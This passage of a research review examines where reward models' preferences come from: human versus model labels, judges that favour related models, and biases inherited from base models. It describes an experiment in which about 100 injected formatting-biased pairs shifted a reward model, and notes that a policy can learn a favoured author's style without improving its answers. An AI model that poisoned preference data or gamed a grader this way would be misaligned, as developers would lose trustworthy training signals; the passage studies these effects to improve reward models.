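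The researchers note that these results are associations, since no one changed the chatbots in PRISM to see whether the reward models would change too. They trained for three passes through the data to study memorization, although performance on unseen pairs was best after one. A developer who stops after one pass would get less memorization. A repeat with a base model three times as large gave similar results.

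The result about chatbots matters for testing reward models, whether or not the association is causal. If a developer sets aside some of PRISM's pairs as a test, those pairs come from the same 21 chatbots as the training pairs, so a reward model that has learned which chatbots usually win will do well. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole chatbots or whole groups of users instead.

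### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and made extra pairs by editing responses. They took responses that contained a list or bold text, removed the formatting, and marked the formatted version as chosen, without involving an annotator. They mixed small amounts of these pairs into the original set, trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on each mixture, and tested it on 200 pairs for each type of formatting, made in the same way.

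| Biased pairs added, as a share of the original set | Prefers bold text (after adding bold pairs) | Prefers lists (after adding list pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000 pairs) | not reported | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the first step for bold text could be due to chance, but the first step for lists is too large for that. About 100 pairs moved the reward model from no preference to a clear one, and the next 900 added only eight points. Since only the added pairs changed, this is much better evidence of cause than any of the comparisons above.

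How surprising the result is depends on what the original set contained, and descriptions of the set conflict. The 2024 version of *From Lists to Emojis* says the researchers deleted every pair in which either response had one of the patterns. The main text of the 2025 version says instead that they kept pairs whose scores differed by more than one point, although a table caption still mentions the deletion.

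If they did delete the patterns, the reward model could learn about lists only from the added pairs, all of which favoured the list, and not from the other 71,600. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the model would then prefer lists, because the weight on a trait depends on how one-sided the relevant pairs are, not on their share of the dataset. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of other pairs would also contain one response with a list and one without, so 100 biased pairs would make little difference. The experiment is therefore most informative about rare traits, such as an emoji or a closing line that only one group of editors adds. A few hundred careless labels could determine how a grader treats such traits.

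The unmodified set also produced a slight preference for bold text, at 57.5%. That is about two standard errors above 50%, so it may be real. If the deletion took place, the preference can't have come from bold text in the training pairs.

The effect on a policy's output is a better guide to the strength of the preference, because a high percentage here, as with FsfairX, doesn't mean that the preference is strong. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write up to 256 responses to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest under a reward model trained on both kinds of biased pair. The share of responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both increases are moderate, and the reward model trained without any biased pairs also raised both shares.

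Training a policy affected formatting more than selection did when the policy wrote new responses in each round and the reward model labelled them. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much formatting as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single batch, and it used more with every further round. A policy that keeps writing new responses can keep finding formats that score well, whereas a fixed batch contains only the formats the policy was already using.

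### Responses from people, editors and models

None of these experiments isolates the effect of who wrote the responses. To do that, a developer would need answers to the same prompts from people, from models, and from editors revising the models' drafts. The same annotators would compare all the answers, and the developer would train graders on different mixtures of the three kinds and test each grader on all three. Comparing existing datasets such as HelpSteer and UltraFeedback is a poor substitute, because they also differ in their prompts, instructions and annotators.

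*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, also examined which chatbots' responses reward models tend to favour. It compared reward models trained on preference data made for the Tulu chatbots with others trained on Skywork's data. Those trained on the Tulu data gave relatively higher scores to Tulu's responses, even after controlling for the base model. The Tulu data contain responses from an earlier stage of Tulu, so the reward models may have learned to favour its style. But Tulu's developers also used the same data to train the final chatbot to write the kind of responses preferred in the data. A reward model trained on those preferences would therefore favour the chatbot's responses even if Tulu had written none of the responses in the data.

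*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) tests how much of each response a reward model needs in training. Reward models trained on only the beginnings of responses did nearly as well as those trained on full responses. The paper repeats the test on SHP, a set of responses written by people. A reward model trained on the full SHP responses got 79.1% of safety comparisons right, compared with 80.5% for one trained on the first halves and 75.9% for one trained on the first quarters. A grader that can do this well from openings may be relying more on tone or format than on whether the argument holds up. If so, that weakness isn't limited to model-written text. However, the experiment doesn't compare graders trained on human-written and model-written text, so it can't show which kind produces more bias.

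The injection experiment suggests that if one kind of author nearly always wins when paired with the other, a grader could learn to prefer that author's style even when the other kind is rare. If people wrote a share s of the responses, models wrote the rest, and the developer paired them at random, the share of pairs with one response of each kind would be 2s(1 − s). That is 50% when people write half the responses, 18% when they write 10%, and about 2% when they write 1%. Even 2% is more than the share of biased pairs that shifted the reward models of Zhang and colleagues. The developer would therefore do better to include good and bad answers from each source than to adjust the proportions. This is an extrapolation, since the injected pairs were identical except for their formatting, and a person's answer differs from a model's in many ways at once.

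Edited responses are the extreme case, because the edited version usually counts as the winner by definition. An editing habit, such as lengthening the coding answers in HelpSteer3, would then be favoured in far more pairs than the 100 that led a reward model to score lists higher.

HelpSteer and COMMUNITY use only one model's responses, which removes the authorship shortcut but narrows the range of styles. Where the shortcut remains, it can affect training even though all the responses then come from the same policy, because the grader recognizes authors only by traits in their text, and the policy can learn to produce those traits. A reward model that has learned to associate GPT-4 with good answers can therefore train a policy to sound like GPT-4, whether or not the policy's answers improve.

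## Training on human labels, model labels and both

The most direct way to find out what a grader gets from its annotators is to have people and models label the same response pairs, train a grader on each set of labels, and compare the graders. Few experiments do exactly this, but several come close. Most of these score the graders on benchmarks, so their results are better evidence of which labels make a grader accurate than of which biases it inherits.

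### Who filters the pairs

Liu and colleagues tested the first round of the pipeline behind SynPref-40M, in which people and models decide which published preference pairs to trust. They started from a reward model trained on a filtered version of Skywork 80K. They took a random sample of unverified pairs, had either people or language models filter it, added the pairs that passed to the training set and retrained the model.

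When several language models voted on each pair, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people left the score 2.3 points above the starting model's. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled added 0.9 points over model labelling without those examples.

The people had a lot of help, however. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues varied what the annotators could use:

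| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a model's description of the pair and a guideline for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full rules, a search engine and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people labelled a different subset of pairs for each version, so they couldn't rely on memory. Before the relabelling, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gains of 0.4 points from unaided people and 0.1 points from models alone could therefore be due to chance. Only the gain from the full protocol is much larger than this variation.

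Most of the benefit seems to come from the protocol, and it's unclear how much of it requires a person. The models that labelled alone in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the developers removed web search from the instructions for any model that couldn't browse. The experiment therefore compares people who could use both search engines and language models to language models that probably couldn't search. A fairer test would give a model working alone the same tools.

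Several of the benchmarks also test whether a reward model prefers correct answers, so annotators who catch more factual errors would raise those scores even if their preferences in style stayed the same.

People seem to contribute more on subjective pairs than on objective ones. When models alone relabelled the gold pairs, they matched 75% of the objective labels and 63% of the subjective ones, while unaided people matched 81% and 76%. In the full method, models that saw similar gold pairs as examples matched 93% of the objective labels and 84% of the subjective ones. But fewer than 20 annotators produced the gold labels, so a model that matches them on subjective pairs has learned the tastes of a small group, including any biases its members share.

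The ablation covers only one of eight rounds. Each round depends on the labels from the one before, so repeating the whole process without people would have taken too long. The effects might well change in later rounds, when models would have more gold examples to learn from and people might have fewer obvious mistakes left to correct.

Labelling models have also improved. Liu and colleagues report that they never got satisfactory results from fully automatic filtering, but they couldn't afford to try the newest reasoning models at scale. The 0.1-point gain is therefore weak evidence about what a current model with a search engine could do, especially on mathematics and code. The 13-point gap on subjective pairs may be harder to close, since a model can't work out through better reasoning alone which of two good answers a particular group of people would like.

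### Sending each pair to a person or a model

Every pair in MultiPref has both human and GPT-4 labels, so researchers can switch the label source of any pair without changing the responses. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the dataset to develop HyPER, a method for deciding which pairs to send to people and which to a model.

A set of 10,000 pairs allows far too many combinations of human and model labels to train a reward model on each. HyPER therefore learns to predict how well a combination will work, as Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a post about the project, explains:

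1. The researchers train reward models on a number of different mixtures and record their scores on RewardBench.
2. For each mixture, they count how many pairs of each kind went to people, such as pairs with long prompts or with two similar responses.
3. They fit a quadratic regression that predicts the score from these counts.
4. They generate many new mixtures, predict a score for each, and choose the mixture with the highest prediction.

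The squared terms in the regression allow the benefit of human labels to level off or reverse. For example, if sending n thousand complex prompts to people changed the predicted score by 2n − 0.25n² points, sending 4,000 would add 4 points and sending 8,000 would add nothing.

Miranda and colleagues found that reward models trained on the chosen mix of human and model labels scored 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only one kind. For MultiPref, models trained with human labels on about 37% of the pairs beat those trained with human labels on all of them. The method also worked on other preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, and with other base models.

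Human labels were most useful for prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need human labels and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for models.

The main weakness of this evidence is that HyPER optimizes for RewardBench scores and is then tested mainly on RewardBench. Safety is one of RewardBench's four categories, so human labels on safety prompts may have helped because they were better, or because they matched RewardBench's criteria for when to refuse. Liu and colleagues also found that reward models that improve from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench don't consistently improve on other benchmarks. In best-of-n tests on other benchmarks, the advantage of HyPER's mixture shrank to 2–3%, which suggests that part of its larger advantage on RewardBench is specific to that benchmark.

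*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that the HyPER experiments leave open whether the gains carry over to training a policy. It also proposes a different goal for dividing labeling between people and models, which is to represent people with different preferences well. This goal can conflict with raising a benchmark average, because a developer who sends people only the pairs that raise the average might leave a model to guess what a minority of users wants.

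Other methods begin with one label source and use the other for difficult cases. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels every pair and a reward model is trained on those labels. People then use the reward model's scores to find and correct groups of pairs that the language model probably labelled wrongly. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a reward model trained on human preferences, and sends a pair to a stronger prompted judge when the reward model's uncertainty is high. This works much better than sending the same number of pairs at random.

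Like consistency filtering, both methods could miss a bias present in all the labels, because the reward model would score the affected pairs confidently. A developer could guard against this by also sending people a small random sample of the pairs that the model scores confidently.

Human labels can also record more than which response won. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, using the level of agreement among each pair's four human annotators as an extra signal. This raised RewardBench scores by 3 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Using annotators' response times as the signal did not help. A developer who pays for four human labels per pair and keeps only the majority verdict loses the information about agreement, though a panel of models might provide something similar.

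### Adding weak labels to good ones

Most developers who have a few good labels and many cheap ones simply pool them. Frankel and colleagues tested this on Skywork 80K. They kept the original labels on 5% of the pairs and had a separate model, the teacher, label the rest. Then they trained the same reward model either on the original labels alone or on the pooled set, and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs:

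| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with the original labels | Accuracy with original labels only | Accuracy with pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% |
| GPT-2 Large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% |

Pooling helped when the teacher agreed with the original labels about three quarters of the time, and hurt when it agreed about two thirds of the time. The break-even point probably depends on the number of good labels, because with more of them the reward model would already be more accurate and a mediocre teacher's labels would add less.

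Frankel and colleagues describe the original labels as human, but most of them came from ArmoRM and GPT-4, so the experiment is really about trusted and untrusted labels.

Pooling may also make a reward model worse when the two label sources have different preferences. In early experiments that Liu and colleagues mention only briefly, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on spurious features such as formatting. The researchers considered the finding too little studied for the main paper. If it holds up, combining labels from people who prefer short answers with labels from a model that rates long ones higher could produce a worse grader than either source alone.

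A small model can sometimes provide better training labels than the people it learned from. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used OPT-125M, a small language model, to label response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and trained a model ten times larger on those labels. Scored with a separate "gold" reward model, the larger model averaged 66.7 when trained on OPT-125M's labels and 65.7 when trained on human labels. When trained on only the 30% of pairs that OPT-125M labeled most confidently, the larger model averaged 70.0.

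OPT-125M was trained on part of the human-labelled data, so its labels indirectly reflect human preferences. Training averages out careless clicks, which may explain why its labels were slightly better than the human ones. Keeping only the most confident 30% of labels removes many close or confusing pairs. Neither step would remove a bias that most of the annotators shared, and the gold reward model might not reveal such a bias if it was trained on labels from similar people.

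*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal representations, to extend a small number of labels to the rest of the same Anthropic set. The comparison models learned from 50,000 original labels, a hundred times as many as the probe started with. Four people, rather than a model, then compared 250 pairs of responses. They preferred the model trained on the probe's labels when the training method was IPO, but the one trained on the original labels when it was DPO. The better label source can therefore depend on the training method, so an experiment with only one method can't show which source is better in general.

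### Judges that favour their relatives

Model labels can also distort the tests that developers use to compare label sources. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots judged by a model related to the one that generated their training data. A chatbot picks up the style of the model that generated its data, and the related judge tends to favour that style.

The paper distinguishes three degrees of relatedness between the judge and the data generator. They can be the same model. One can be a fine-tuned version of the other or have been trained on its outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.

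In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. They then compared the three resulting student models in pairs on two sets of test questions, prompting the models that had written the training answers to act as judges.

For each student, let W be its win rate according to its own judge, and V its win rate according to the other student's judge. The judges' bias towards it is

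(W − V) / (W + V)

and the preference leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students. If both students win 60% of the time according to their own judge and 40% according to the other, the score is 20%. If the judges agree on the win rates, it is 0.

With Mistral 7B as the base model, and GPT-4o and Gemini as the data generators, the scores were:

| How the judge is related to the data generator | Preference leakage score |
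|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The effect therefore survives an intermediate model almost intact, but mostly disappears between distant members of a family.

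It also depends heavily on the models. With the larger Qwen 2.5 14B as the base model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 27.9%. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% with Mistral and 21.9% with Qwen, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero with both base models.

One biased judge is enough to produce a high score. Suppose GPT-4o considers the two students equally good, while Gemini picks its own student 75% of the time. The score is then 27%, even though GPT-4o shows no favouritism. Something like this may have happened, since all the high scores involve Gemini, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar tastes. The score also includes no human verdicts, so a high score shows that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but not which judge is right.

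There is good evidence that style is involved. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' responses to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. The judges were poor at recognizing their own students' responses when asked, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time. This suggests that a judge can reward a familiar style without recognizing its source.

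The version of the experiment most relevant to reward models used the related models only to supply labels. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the students on text written by people. They then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better response in each pair of existing UltraFeedback responses, and trained the students on those choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to a student winning about 53% of the time with its own judge and 47% with the other.

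Li and colleagues credit DPO with the drop from 23.6% to 5.2%, because they think it makes a model less likely to memorize its training data. But the students also had much less of GPT-4o's and Gemini's style to copy, since those models hadn't written any of the responses they labelled. Whichever explanation is right, 5.2% is a better guide than 23.6% to what a model passes on through its labels alone. Several rounds of training against a reward model could make the effect larger, as they did with formatting.

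Leakage makes comparisons of human and model labels harder to interpret. If GPT-4 labels one training set, people label another, and GPT-4 then judges the two resulting chatbots, the chatbot trained on GPT-4's labels has an advantage unrelated to quality. A developer can avoid this by having people, or an unrelated model, judge the chatbots.

### The case for model labels

The most obvious argument for model labels is that they are cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimate that each human label cost them between 10 and 70 cents and took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. In an example budget, they assume 50 cents for a human label and 5 cents for a model label.

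The savings are only worthwhile if model labels work as well as human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared reward models trained on human labels with reward models trained on a language model's labels. Those trained on human labels were better at predicting people's choices on held-out pairs, but they had an advantage on this test because the held-out labels came from the same source as their training labels. Policies trained with the model's feedback did about as well as those trained with human feedback on two tasks and better on a third. The study is old and covers only three tasks, but it is still a good reason not to choose a label source by accuracy alone.

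Supporters of model labels also point out that models are consistent. A model doesn't get tired after 200 comparisons, and a developer can ask several models and keep only the pairs on which they agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) did this for grammar corrections. Among pairs where human judges reached a consensus, the models' labels matched it 77.4% of the time when all three model votes agreed and 57.9% of the time when they split. Agreement among models is therefore a useful sign of a good label, but on nearly a quarter of the unanimous pairs, the models chose the response that people liked less.

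The same study checked whether its models were biased towards corrections that rewrite a sentence instead of making small repairs. People chose the rewrite 83.3% of the time and the models 66.7%. These percentages seem to come from only 12 pairs, so they can't establish a difference, but they don't suggest that the models were biased towards rewrites.

The third argument is scale, where the results depend on whether the labels are checked. Using an early version of SynPref-40M, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered pairs to the training set and saw almost no improvement, whereas filtered pairs kept improving the reward model as their number grew. They also reversed the labels on pairs that their filters had rejected. Adding these pairs to the 26 million good ones raised the average score of their best reward model from 85.8 to 88.6. People who checked a sample of the reversed labels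 agreed with 92% of them.

The rejected pairs were worth training on once their labels were corrected, so the responses can't have been the main problem. Models and reward models made most of these corrections, but they relied on a much smaller set of human labels. The result supports using model labels at scale as long as some human judgements guide them.

### The case for human labels

The strongest argument for human labels is that people are independent of the models being judged. Recent work suggests that newer model judges still favour answers from their own family. In a test with medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. Seven of the eight judges favoured their own answers even without a list of criteria that might have suited their style.

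Some apparent favouritism may be justified, since a model that writes good answers may also be right to prefer them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that some researchers have used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified preference from bias. In the medical test, all the judges ranked the same answers, which makes better quality a less likely explanation. However, the family figure includes answers that the judge itself wrote, so it doesn't separate a model's preference for its relatives' answers from its preference for its own.

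People can also supply preferences that models don't have. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human comparisons of where to place advertisements in a chatbot's responses. Qwen3-8B was the worst of the judges at predicting these comparisons before training, but after training on them it did significantly better than much stronger prompted judges. The effect was larger when the advertisements had no label and the model had to work out how each one affected the reading experience. Training on the stronger models' labels, however many, would not have taught Qwen3-8B this, at least with the prompts the researchers used.

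A developer who uses a model to label data has to choose which one. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that model judges differ in what they prefer. For example, three of the four judges were biased towards long responses, but a Skywork reward model was not.

Human labels are independent only if people make them without a model's help. In the Skywork ablations, labels from unaided annotators barely improved the reward model, and the most useful human labels were also the ones most exposed to the models' preferences. That exposure may be acceptable for questions of fact, because an annotator can check what a model found. There is nothing to check on questions of taste, so a developer who wants independent labels would do better to hire more annotators and have them work without models.

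## What comes from the base model and not from the labels

A grader's base model learns from an enormous amount of text before it is trained on any labels, so some of the grader's preferences may come from that text. Researchers look for these preferences by training different base models on the same labels. If the resulting graders differ, the annotators can't be the reason.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports a minimal version of this experiment. It compares reward models trained on the same labels but built on base models with different random seeds for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. When two of these reward models each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Several of the responses may have been about equally good, so a small difference in scores could change the pick. The result shows that the labels leave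 a lot undecided, but it doesn't show that one family of base models leans in a particular direction, because random seeds don't favour any particular trait.

### Every word as an answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, a method for finding such leanings. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that a language model reads and writes as a single unit. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000.

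One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data, one from Gemma and one from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model scored versions of "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. The researchers suggested that one model had learned more from training for harmlessness and the other more from training for helpfulness. But if both learned from the same data, the data alone can't explain the difference.

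Across all ten models, the base model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. Its effect became small and statistically uncertain once the researchers controlled for each model's RewardBench rank. That adjustment may understate the base model's role, because the three highest-ranked models were all built on Gemma.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 prompts and ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. In the main test, they scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value, and they searched the full vocabulary only in other analyses. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

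Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, and the models' preferences reversed between the two. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did when the prompt asked for the best thing, and lower when it asked for the worst. Communion words showed the opposite pattern. A reward model that scored "love" highly regardless of the prompt would have ranked it high in both cases.

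The averages for the two families were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart, so the families overlap a great deal. If the rankings followed normal distributions, a randomly chosen ranking from the family that favours a kind of word would place it higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time. Even the Llama-based models averaged more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

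A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher in both cases, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a moral preference.

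Comparing these ten models can't isolate the base model's effect. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. The ten models also come from several developers who used different data.

### Tracing the difference to word probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so researchers can ask it the same questions without a reward model. Christian and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B this way, using 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and these preferences again reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing.

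In tests, the models differed from each other in the same way before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The difference therefore didn't begin with the annotators that Meta and Google employed.

The researchers also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. Training with a drift penalty of strength β ideally multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β), and this calculation also works backwards. If P₁ is the probability that one model gives to an answer and P₂ is the probability that another model gives to it, then the reward that would turn the first model into the second is

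implicit reward = β ln(P₂ / P₁) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.1 and Llama with probability 0.3, the implicit reward for "Freedom" is ln 3, or 1.10, with β set to 1 and the constant left out.

The trouble is that rare tokens dominate this ranking. A scrap of code with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama would get 13.8, although neither model would ever say it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

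weighted score = ½(P₁ + P₂) × ln(P₂ / P₁)

"Freedom" now gets 0.22 and the scrap of code about 0.000007. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience". All ten then had the highest weighted scores, as long as the test prompts had the same format as the training prompts.

The reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B scored "Freedom" highest of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chatbots, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. This is strong evidence that the two families differ, but it comes from a single question, the one that first revealed the contrast.

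### Retraining on identical pairs

To test whether a reward model keeps these preferences, Christian and colleagues trained their own from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same pairs and settings for both. Some runs used the 77,000 pairs of Skywork 80K v0.2, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. They repeated the token search on each model every 1,000 training steps.

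In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The rankings then settled, and a gap remained until training ended at step 9,578. Training on the labels brought the two models closer together. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one came to score "families" higher and "decision" lower.

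The amount of data mattered more than its source. Offsetting the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 pairs. By that standard, the 40,476 human comparisons in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference would be too few. But the threshold is rough, since it is based on small models and two kinds of value.

It also doesn't hold for every base model. A reward model trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the others didn't narrow at all on the Skywork pairs, and remained after 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

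Another developer's reward models still showed a large gap between Gemma and Llama after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That developer's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its preferences too. Christian and colleagues may also have limited the change by using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A developer who retrained all the weights might need fewer pairs, or more if the extra trainable weights only helped the model memorize them.

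The gap may last partly because few preference pairs depend on whether freedom is better than love. Where the labels provide little information, the score depends on how the base model already represents the words, as it can with spurious features. If so, the base model should matter less for traits that differ in thousands of pairs, such as length.

Neither preference is necessarily a fault. Christian and colleagues didn't ask the annotators, or anyone else, which words they would choose, so the experiment shows that two reward models differ but not which one is closer to people's preferences.

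### From single words to full answers

Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit the questions they can ask, and that they trained only small models. They point to their 2025 study, in which they used an automated search to find longer high-scoring answers and saw similar patterns. But that search covered only one reward model, built on Gemma, so it can't show that Gemma and Llama still differ when answers are longer.

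*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test by comparing reward models on questions about mathematics and general knowledge. Three of the models came from the pipeline behind SynPref-40M and differ only in their base model. A fourth has the same Llama base as one of those three, but the Allen Institute for AI trained it on different data.

| Base model | Training data | How often it preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user | Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness |
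|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork's filtered pairs | 31% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | Skywork's filtered pairs | 24% | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Skywork's filtered pairs | 43% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu pairs and Skywork 80K | 58% | 0.27 |

The percentages cover only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. The correlations come from a test in which the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer. A well-calibrated reward model should give higher scores to high confidence when it can identify the correct answer.

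Switching the base model from Llama to Qwen at 8 billion parameters, with the same Skywork data, changed the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions by 7 points. Switching the training data and recipe on the same Llama base changed it by 27. For confidence, the difference was larger between the two bases than between the two recipes. So the base model affects judgements of longer answers, but how much depends on the trait. The base model's size also matters, since the two Qwen-based models differed by 19 points on wrong suggestions. The percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because each model had its own set of questions it could answer.

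*RewardBench 2* shows a similar division for accuracy. On mathematics, reward models trained on the combined Tulu and Skywork pairs scored 71.6% when built on a Qwen chatbot and 57.9% when built on an early Tulu chatbot. The data mattered more on a test of whether an answer stays on topic, where reward models built on that same Tulu chatbot scored 71.3% when trained on the Tulu pairs and 93.7% when trained on Skywork's.

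Some of what a grader inherits from its base model may come from earlier annotators. *RewardBench 2* compares reward models built on the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B and on chatbots fine-tuned from it. When trained on the same pairs, the reward model built on the pretrained model averaged 64.9% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the one built on the early Tulu chatbot and 72.8% for the one built on Meta's own chatbot, which had learned from human preferences. Later stages of Tulu's training lowered the chatbots' safety scores, and the reward models built on those chatbots also scored lower on safety.

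Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in policies. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, they used a psychological model of polite speech to track how chatbots weigh competing goals during preference training. The largest shifts came early in training, and the base model and its pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

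### When the reward model and the policy are related

Prompted judges tend to favour answers from related models, and *RewardBench 2* finds a slight version of the same preference in reward models. The researchers collected eight models' answers to 977 prompts and had reward models rank them. Some models' answers may have been better, so the researchers compared the reward models with one another. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than reward models built on Qwen or Tulu did, and the same held for the other two families. The pattern remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, so the labels can't fully explain it.

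A shared origin matters much more when a reward model trains a policy. The researchers took the early Tulu chatbot as the policy and trained it by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, including three deliberately bad ones. Here are the other 14:

| Reward model | Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* | Score when it picks the best of 16 responses | Score of the policy it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
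| Built on Tulu, data include Tulu pairs (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, Skywork pairs only (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Meta's Llama chatbot, data include Tulu pairs (3 models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared. The policy scored 54.1 before training. The three Llama-based reward models were the most accurate and the best at picking responses, yet they barely improved the policy. All nine reward models in the first row raised the policy's score by more than five points, including one with an accuracy of 49.8%. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't eliminate this difference.

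Tulu and Meta's chatbot both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so this result must come from what the two developers did after pretraining. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to particular models' styles could partly explain it. They found that reward models' scores correlate with how typical a response is of a given language model, but only weakly, at about 0.1 on average. The result comes from just three Llama-based reward models and one policy, so it's unclear how general the problem is.

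*RewardBench 2* advises developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished model. But a reward model built this way may share the policy's habits and fail to discourage them. *Helping or Herding?* gives some reason for concern, because it found that when one reward model picked the best response, others from the same pretraining run also scored that response too highly. Developers who train with a related reward model would therefore do better to check the results with an unrelated one.

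## Tests of finished reward models

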